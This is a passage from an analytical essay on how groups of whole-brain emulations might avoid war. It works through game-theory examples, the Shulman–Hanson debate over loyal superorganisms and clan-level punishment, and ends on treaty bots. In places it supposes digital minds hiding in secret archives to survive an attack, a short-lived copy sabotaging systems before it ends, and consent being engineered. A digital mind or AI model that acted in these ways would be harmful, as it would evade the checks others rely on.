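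The 2026 hardware estimate suggests a slower start. A group of 100 emulations would need 2 million chips, about a tenth of the world's AI chips. If the group doubled every month, it would need all of them in just over three months. Each emulation would also have to earn about $8,000 per subjective hour to pay for its hardware. Growing at Hanson's rate would require much cheaper emulations and far more chip factories.

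Software could still shift power suddenly. If A found a way to run each emulation on half as many chips, it could double its population without buying more chips, and its chance of winning could rise from 50 to 67 percent. An improvement as large as Carlsmith's figures allow would multiply A's population more than a thousand times. B could miss such a change even if it monitored A's chip deliveries for years.

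In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that this theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The two-period example assumes that a war today settles everything, which is doubtful for emulations because A might return from a hidden archive. Suppose that after B wins, there is a 30 percent chance that A returns and takes the whole second period. B's expected gain from attacking falls from 130 to 0.7 × 170 − 10 = 109. If B's later chance of winning is 20 percent, B now does better by keeping the peace, even if A sets the later terms. A hidden archive could therefore protect A from a preventive attack if B knew it might exist and A could get new hardware.

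The same theory also applies to surprise attack. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's account of Powell's argument, a side that doesn't strike first lets the advantage pass to its opponent, which is equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power. In the earlier example, waiting could reduce A's chance of winning from 0.75 to 0.4 in a single day.

### Matching growth and sharing ownership

Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities to prevent dangerous shifts of power between AI systems and humans. A and B could similarly agree to grow at the same rate, which would keep their capacities in a fixed ratio. A might accept this even though it could grow faster. Suppose that without a limit on A's growth, B's chance of winning a later war would fall to 10 percent. B would then attack now, and A could expect only 50 units. If A limits its growth so that B's later chance is 30 percent, A can give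 B everything in the first period and 35 units in the second, and keep the remaining 65. B gets 135 units in total, and both do better than they would in a war.

Revising the division more often would be a poor substitute for limiting growth. If A gained two percentage points every week and the terms changed to match, B could foresee its position in six months and would have nearly the same reason to attack today. Counting chips wouldn't be enough either, because software can improve too. The two sides could agree to share every improvement to the emulator, or to develop it in the open, as Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend for secure computers, but each would still have a strong reason to keep its best discovery secret.

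Shared ownership would give B part of whatever A gained. But if B only held shares in A's data centres, A could cancel them once it was strong enough. Shared ownership prevents war only if A would lose a lot by seizing the property. Suppose the new chips need signatures from both sides, so that A would lose 25 units instead of 10 by fighting in the second period. If B's chance of winning by then is 10 percent, A can secure only 65 by fighting, so B can count on as much as 35 from peace in that period. In total, peace could be worth 135 to B, compared with 130 from war. B could misuse its signature to demand more, so the treaty would have to limit when B may refuse to sign.

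A and B could also house their emulations in the same buildings. If striking first then made the attacker lose another 20 units of its own hardware, A's demand in the surprise-attack example would fall from 60 to 40 and B's from 45 to 25, leaving plenty of room for a settlement. Sharing buildings protects better against bombs than against hackers, because a hacker can choose which machines to damage. It would also give each side access to the other's power and cables.

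Shared political institutions could protect an agreement further. Goldstein suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic government, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. If every emulation had a vote, though, A could win an election by copying its supporters. Giving each group a fixed share of the votes would prevent this, but if A grew stronger, its share would no longer match its strength, and it might prefer to leave.

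Protection also takes resources for as long as it is needed, which can itself become a reason for war. Powell notes that a state may choose to fight if deterring attacks for ever would take more resources than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose A and B each have 50 units of capacity and use 8 of them in every period on guards, spare sites and security checks. Peace leaves each with 42 units a period. In a war, each would lose 15 units once, and the winner would have all 100 units and no rival to guard against. With even odds, war has the higher expected value for each side if they look ahead two periods. If they could reduce protection to 1 unit each per period, they would have to look more than fifteen periods ahead before war seemed worthwhile.

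## Keeping cooperation going among many groups

A and B could spend less on guards if each had more to lose by cheating. A group has more to lose if it expects to trade with the other side again, or if its other trading partners will hear that it cheated.

### When the next deal is worth enough

Suppose groups A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly using a strategy called grim trigger, in which each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Let δ be the value of a payoff in the next round as a fraction of its value now. A group that always cooperates gets 3 a round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A group that cheats today gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when the next round matters at least half as much as this one (δ ≥ ½).

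For other payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for cheating a cooperator, R for joint cooperation and P for joint defection. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing repeated games with an AI, uses payoffs of 37, 30 and 17, which lower the threshold to 0.35. The paper also notes that joint defection remains an equilibrium of any repeated prisoner's dilemma. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but two groups that already distrust each other may never start cooperating.

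Fast growth makes the threshold harder to reach. If the economy doubles every month, a payoff a month away is worth half as much as the same payoff now, because a unit invested today would become two by then. Groups that dealt with each other once a month would be exactly at the threshold, with δ = 0.5. If they split the same business into weekly deals, δ would rise to about 0.85. The problem would also disappear if the stakes grew as fast as the economy.

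A fixed last day is more damaging. Neither side has a reason to cooperate on that day, so neither can reward good behaviour on the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* discusses this as the chainstore paradox. A and B would do better to leave the end date of their treaty open.

### Punishing by mistake

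The grim trigger works badly if either side can misread what the other did. If there is a 2 percent chance each round that either side mistakes cooperation for cheating, cooperation lasts 50 rounds on average, and then both sides get 1 a round forever. With δ at 0.9, this is worth the same as a steady 2.7 a round. With δ at 0.99, it is worth only about 1.7, because groups that care more about the distant future lose more when cooperation ends.

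Tit for tat retaliates only once for each defection, but when both sides use it, one mistake can start a long chain in which they take turns defecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, even a tiny rate of error eventually lowers their average payoff to what they would get by choosing at random, which is 2.25 a round with the usual payoffs.

More forgiveness helps, up to a point. Suppose B ignores a defection with probability g and otherwise retaliates once. If A defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it gains 2 at first and loses 3 in the next round if B retaliates. When both rounds count equally, A gains nothing overall by defecting as long as its expected loss, 3(1 − g), is at least 2, so B can forgive up to a third of defections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 25 percent for these payoffs, but the general formula it quotes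 also yields a third.

B could instead wait for stronger evidence. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who agree to randomise their actions in certain proportions but can see only what the others do. For example, A might promise to toss a coin each day to decide whether to open its data centre to inspectors. If B finds it closed one day, B can't tell whether A tossed the coin. Ten closed days in a row would be suspicious, since the chance that an honest A would close on all of any given ten days is only about one in a thousand.

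They propose two kinds of test. A continuous test keeps the chance of ever punishing an innocent player below a chosen limit, but their proof that it deters cheating covers only players who cheat at a constant rate. Checking the record in fixed batches deters any pattern of cheating but gives no such limit on false punishment over the whole agreement.

Evidence that somebody cheated may also fail to show who did it. In an example in *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025), two players see only a good or a bad public signal, and either player could be at fault for a bad one. They must then punish both or neither. The same could happen to groups that share a network and find that somebody has sabotaged it. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that a future society would be less stable if cyberattacks became harder to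 trace.

### A copy that ends tonight

Hanson expects most of the work in an emulation economy to be done by spurs, copies that end or retire by the end of a workday. If A sends a spur to buy chips and will end it tonight, the spur has no next round, so δ is zero. Dealing with the seller ten times before evening wouldn't help, since both know which deal is the last. The spur might cooperate with a copy of itself because it expects both to choose alike, but it has no such reason with a stranger. It would have to cooperate out of concern for those who will still be there tomorrow, above all its clan.

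The seller need not meet the clan again, as long as others hear about the cheating. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a paper on gossip among AI agents, models strangers who alternate between giving and receiving help. The giver loses c and the receiver gains b. If everyone sees every refusal and stops helping for ever after the first one, cooperation can last when δ is at least c/b. If c is 1 and b is 3, the threshold is one third. But with a thousand clans, somebody would soon refuse by accident or malice, and all help would end. Boycotting only the offender's clan would do less damage.

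Suppose a clan has 100 members, and other groups respond to proven cheating by refusing to cooperate with any member for one round. Each member gets 1 instead of 3, so the clan loses 200. If the spur cares about every member as much as itself, and gives tomorrow's losses 0.9 of the weight of today's, it counts the punishment as a loss of 180. Cheating to gain 2 then loses more than it gains on average if the chance of detection is above 2/180, or about 1.1 percent. If the boycott hit only one member, the loss would count as 1.8, too little to deter the spur even if detection were certain.

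| How much the spur cares about each member, compared with itself | Detection needed to deter a cheat worth 2 | Detection needed to deter a cheat worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1.1% | 28% |
| One tenth as much | 11% | Even certainty is not enough |
| One hundredth as much | Even certainty is not enough | Even certainty is not enough |

Clan punishment therefore works well against petty fraud by loyal spurs. It gives much less protection against a spur that has a chance to steal a data centre or no longer cares about its clan.

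### Punishing a hundred for one

The obvious objection is that 99 of the 100 did nothing wrong. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies might share responsibility, since the law already holds people responsible for what they did many years ago, and two copies may be more alike than a person and their distant past self. This argument is convincing for copies that split off after the plan began, because they remember making it. But a copy that split off ten years earlier is more like a brother, and courts shouldn't punish people for a brother's crime. Punishing either kind of copy could still deter the spur, because it may care about both.

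Large clans would also suffer more from false accusations. If each of 100 members makes one deal a day, and one honest deal in a thousand looks like cheating, the clan will face at least one false accusation on about 10 percent of days. With 1,000 members, that rises to 63 percent. Other groups would need to demand much stronger proof before boycotting a large clan, or use a milder punishment.

A boycott also hurts the groups that carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma, they get 1 instead of 3 from each lost deal, so they lose another 200 by punishing the clan. They will be tempted to forgive, and a spur that foresees this has less reason to fear a boycott.

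The clan has good reason to disown the cheat. It can claim that the spur had gone mad or wasn't really a member, and the spur no longer exists to contradict it. If other groups accept such excuses, the threat of punishment will no longer deter cheating. If they never accept any, the clan will hide its cheats, because it is certain to lose 200 if it confesses, but if it hides them it loses 200 only if somebody finds out.

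A smaller penalty for clans that confess would help. If the penalty is 20 when a clan reports a cheat and 200 when others catch it hiding one, the clan does better to report whenever the chance of discovery is above 10 percent. A penalty of 20 is still ten times what the cheat gained. Hanson expects emulations to want reliable records of who was copied from whom. If a public register listed every copy at the moment it started, a clan couldn't disown a copy later.

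### Fines instead of boycotts

A court could deter the same cheat with far less loss. If cheating has a 10 percent chance of being detected, any fine above 20 outweighs a gain of 2. A fine of 20 spread over the clan's 100 members is 0.2 each, and the victim receives it. A boycott, by contrast, destroys deals worth 400 between the clan and its partners.

Fining the clan also works when a spur has already ended and can't be fined or imprisoned itself. Hanson predicts that clans will be units of liability and finance, and that police spurs will search private records and report only the crimes they find. For minds that would gladly sacrifice themselves, Bostrom and Shulman suggest directing sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created the minds. For instance, if a superorganism cared only about building a cathedral, a court could fine the building fund.

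All this requires a court that both clans obey. The longest-running dispute about emulation politics is over how much emulations could achieve through loyalty, without such courts.

### Shulman's case for superorganisms

Shulman's argument starts with productivity. People work far better at some moments than at others, so a superorganism could save a worker at its best, start a fresh copy for each short job and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour. A superorganism could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the copies that learned best and delete the rest. If some of these methods worked only on one kind of mind, outsiders couldn't use them, and the superorganism's lead would grow.

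These methods need workers who accept being ended. Shulman thinks some people would, because they see the existence of a sufficiently similar successor as their own survival. Others might accept it for a cause. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. Even someone who cared only about her own future copies would want to train them to care about one another.

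Shared values could replace some laws as well. If an emulation with a rare skill copied itself without limit, its wages would fall to roughly the cost of its hardware. A superorganism could agree to make fewer copies, keep wages high and spend the profit on further improvements, without a patent office to restrain its members.

Competition would then spread such groups, because a slightly more productive lineage could outbid the rest for hardware. A lineage that began as 1 percent of the population and grew 10 percent a month faster than the rest would make up half the population in about four years. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind a rival that allowed them, and the rival might also be more willing to accept enormous losses in a war.

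Finally, Shulman thinks superorganisms could form a single world order by extending the joint inspection teams that police a treaty between two powers. Bostrom calls such an order a singleton. It would be meant to stop a race in which every group has to try risky changes to its members' brains because its rivals do. Some changes would raise output but also the risk of madness or altered values.

A partial ban might be useless, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a lake that a single polluter can spoil. If each of a thousand clans had a 99.9 percent chance of obeying a ban, the chance that all of them would obey would be only 37 percent. This helps explain why Shulman wants worldwide enforcement. But he fears that competition might already have changed emulations beyond recognition by the time they achieved that, so he recommends choosing and testing the first ones carefully.

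### Hanson's case for property and trade

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that shared values are an easy way to achieve coordination, though he doesn't deny that coordination can bring huge gains. Values may be mixed up with everything else a brain has learned, rather than kept in a small separate file that a superorganism could give to every member. As copies adapt to different jobs, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting every difference could take a lot of work.

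Hanson thinks loyalty weakens as groups grow, in nature as well as in human organisations, since the parts of one animal share aims more closely than the members of a species do. If copying makes loyalty easier to maintain, he would expect somewhat larger loyal groups, but not a single worldwide one.

Copies with identical values can still coordinate badly. Suppose fires break out in two data centres, and two new copies in identical situations each decide which data centre to save. They want the same thing, but because they also reason in the same way, they both go to the same fire. A simple rule sending one left and the other right would fix this. It is much harder to write rules for a million copies that each know something the others don't.

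A numerical example illustrates Hanson's objection about innovation. Suppose one copy has become a surgeon and scores 10 at surgery and 2 at accounts, while another has become an accountant and has the reverse scores. A template that is good on average scores 7 at both. A firm with the two specialists gets a total of 20 from its two departments, while a firm that uses only the template gets 14. The superorganism could keep a separate template for each job, much as a body has both liver cells and nerve cells. But surgeons and accountants would then have different experiences, and the group would again have to stop their values from drifting apart.

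Genetic and cultural evolution have long adapted human minds to loyal teams, so Hanson suspects that making emulations even more loyal would weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains more easily than devotion to a common cause. The threat of starvation pushed farmers to use their land well without any such devotion. An emulation could similarly agree, before its creation, to start life with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and Hanson thinks applying the same rights within a clan would take little extra effort.

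The two agree more about short-lived copies, or spurs, than this dispute suggests. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson also relies on spurs, and he expects emulations to think of a spur's end as choosing not to remember something. If he is right, emulations might accept being ended even if they aren't loyal to a superorganism. A contract to end a spur on time can also be enforced, because whoever runs the computer can stop the program. The contract gives less protection against a resentful spur that spends its last hour on sabotage.

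Hanson's argument is strongest in an ordinary economy with working courts, where jobs vary and people learn from them, while Shulman's is strongest beyond the reach of courts, as in a war or a struggle over stolen minds, and for short, repetitive work that a tested copy can do without learning anything. This makes loyal armies and police forces more plausible than a single loyal economy. Faster communication wouldn't clearly favor either argument, because it would help a superorganism both manage work itself and buy the same work from outsiders.

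Willingness to be ended doesn't make the practice fair. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect economic pressure to erase minds as soon as better ones are available. They suggest that a mind that dies young when it could have lived for a long time might have an especially strong claim to resources for a longer life. In later work, they add that somebody could engineer consent as well as copy the people who give it most readily.

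### Hamilton's rule and social insects

According to Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, natural selection favours self-sacrifice for a relative when rb > c. Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so the relative must gain more than twice what the helper loses. For exact copies r is 1, so any gain larger than the loss is enough.

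This seems to support Shulman. When a reset ends one copy and starts another on the same computer, the lineage loses one member and gains one, so there is little selection against resets. Ants, bees and termites are not exact copies of their relatives, yet most of their workers never breed and spend their lives helping to raise those relatives, and some die defending the nest.

But close relatedness isn't enough to produce such a colony. Human siblings are about as closely related as many termite siblings, yet people have no sterile worker caste. Identical twins have an r of 1, but they marry, move away and compete for jobs like anybody else. Hamilton's rule describes what selection favours over many generations, not what a person wants. A newly scanned human would have motives that evolved among people who rarely had an identical twin.

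Those motives could change quickly if employers copied only the most self-sacrificing workers. This would be more like dog breeding than ant evolution, and the result would depend on what employers wanted. An employer might well prefer a brilliant engineer who complained about being ended to a mediocre one who didn't.

The simple rule also assumes that each act of help adds a fixed benefit. If it takes ten guards to stop a raid, one guard may be useless and an eleventh may add nothing. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) covers such cases by adding more terms to the rule. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on that work, gives the example of an effect that depends on the square of the amount of help. The condition then becomes b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ > c, where b₁ and r₁ are the benefit and relatedness for the ordinary effect, and b₂ and r₂ are those for the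 squared effect. Knowing that two emulations are copies would therefore not be enough to predict whether selection favours a sacrifice. One would also need to know how the benefit changes as more copies join in, which nobody can yet measure.

### Peace inside clans and conflict between them

Ants that cooperate closely within a colony often fight neighbouring colonies to the death. Bostrom and Shulman warn that human and digital societies face a similar danger, in which better coordination within small groups can make the larger society harder to coordinate. For example, companies that find it easier to form a cartel can resist the laws meant to control them. A clan that supplied most of the world's surgeons could act as a cartel without meeting in secret, since its members might all refuse low wages out of loyalty.

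They mention several other ways coordination could go wrong. A government that could reliably prevent revolt would find it easier to take an unwilling population to war. People who could bind themselves to a faction might lock in their loyalty and grow more hostile to outsiders. A superorganism with members in many countries might survive any one country's attempt to restrain it.

Loyalty can also turn small quarrels into large ones. Two clans of 100 members have 10,000 possible pairs with one member from each. If each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious quarrel on any day, some pair will quarrel on about 1 percent of days. If every member joined in, each of those quarrels would become a conflict between the clans. Clans of 1,000 would be drawn into conflict on 63 percent of days. Each side might also see the other's retaliation as a fresh offence, as in the long chains of defection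 between two tit-for-tat players.

Mark Weiner argues in his lead essay for Cato Unbound (2014) that individual freedom may need a strong state to enforce contracts and suppress feuds between human clans. He thinks people ruled by a clan lack a claim to rights of their own. An emulation that depended on its clan for hardware, work and legal protection might be in a similar position, especially if the clan also held its saved state.

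Hanson expects other institutions to keep clans in check. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, he argues that industrial societies deliberately gave up some of the cooperation that strong families offered because they needed people to move to new cities, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers. Copies would have even stronger reasons to favour their own clan, so he predicts that firms and cities will watch for nepotism and avoid relying too heavily on any one clan. In *The Age of Em*, he adds that nepotism could make expert advice less reliable, and that shifting coalitions of clans might dominate politics and do great harm.

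*What If Everyone Was A Clone?* is a thought experiment in which clans gradually settle into the occupations they do best. This specialisation could encourage peace, since a clan of surgeons would need the clan that makes its chips. The essay also raises the possibility of extreme codes of honour and suggests that factionalism would make democracy much harder.

Even peaceful clans might ruin a common fund by copying themselves. Suppose ten clans of 10 members share 100 units equally per head, so each clan gets 10. If one clan doubles its membership, it gets about 18 units. If all of them double, each clan gets 10 again, but each member gets half as much as before. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of a book by Bostrom, notes that parents could provide for their offspring from their own resources instead. In the example above, the clans could agree on a fixed share for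 each clan, however many copies it made.

Fast minds would have less calendar time to settle such disputes. At five times human speed, a century of subjective history takes twenty calendar years. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and revolutions came as often as in the past, but measured in digital minds' time, an ordinary human would have to live through an implausible number of them.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals could build "treaty bots", artificial minds that judge whether somebody has broken an agreement and enforce the penalty. Both sides could help design the bot, or the less skilled side could design it and the more skilled side inspect it, which would make it harder for the experts to hide a back door. Such a bot could act as a court between clans that had no other. But the clans would first have to agree on the terms, and Bostrom and Shulman are less confident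 that such technology would help them reach agreement.
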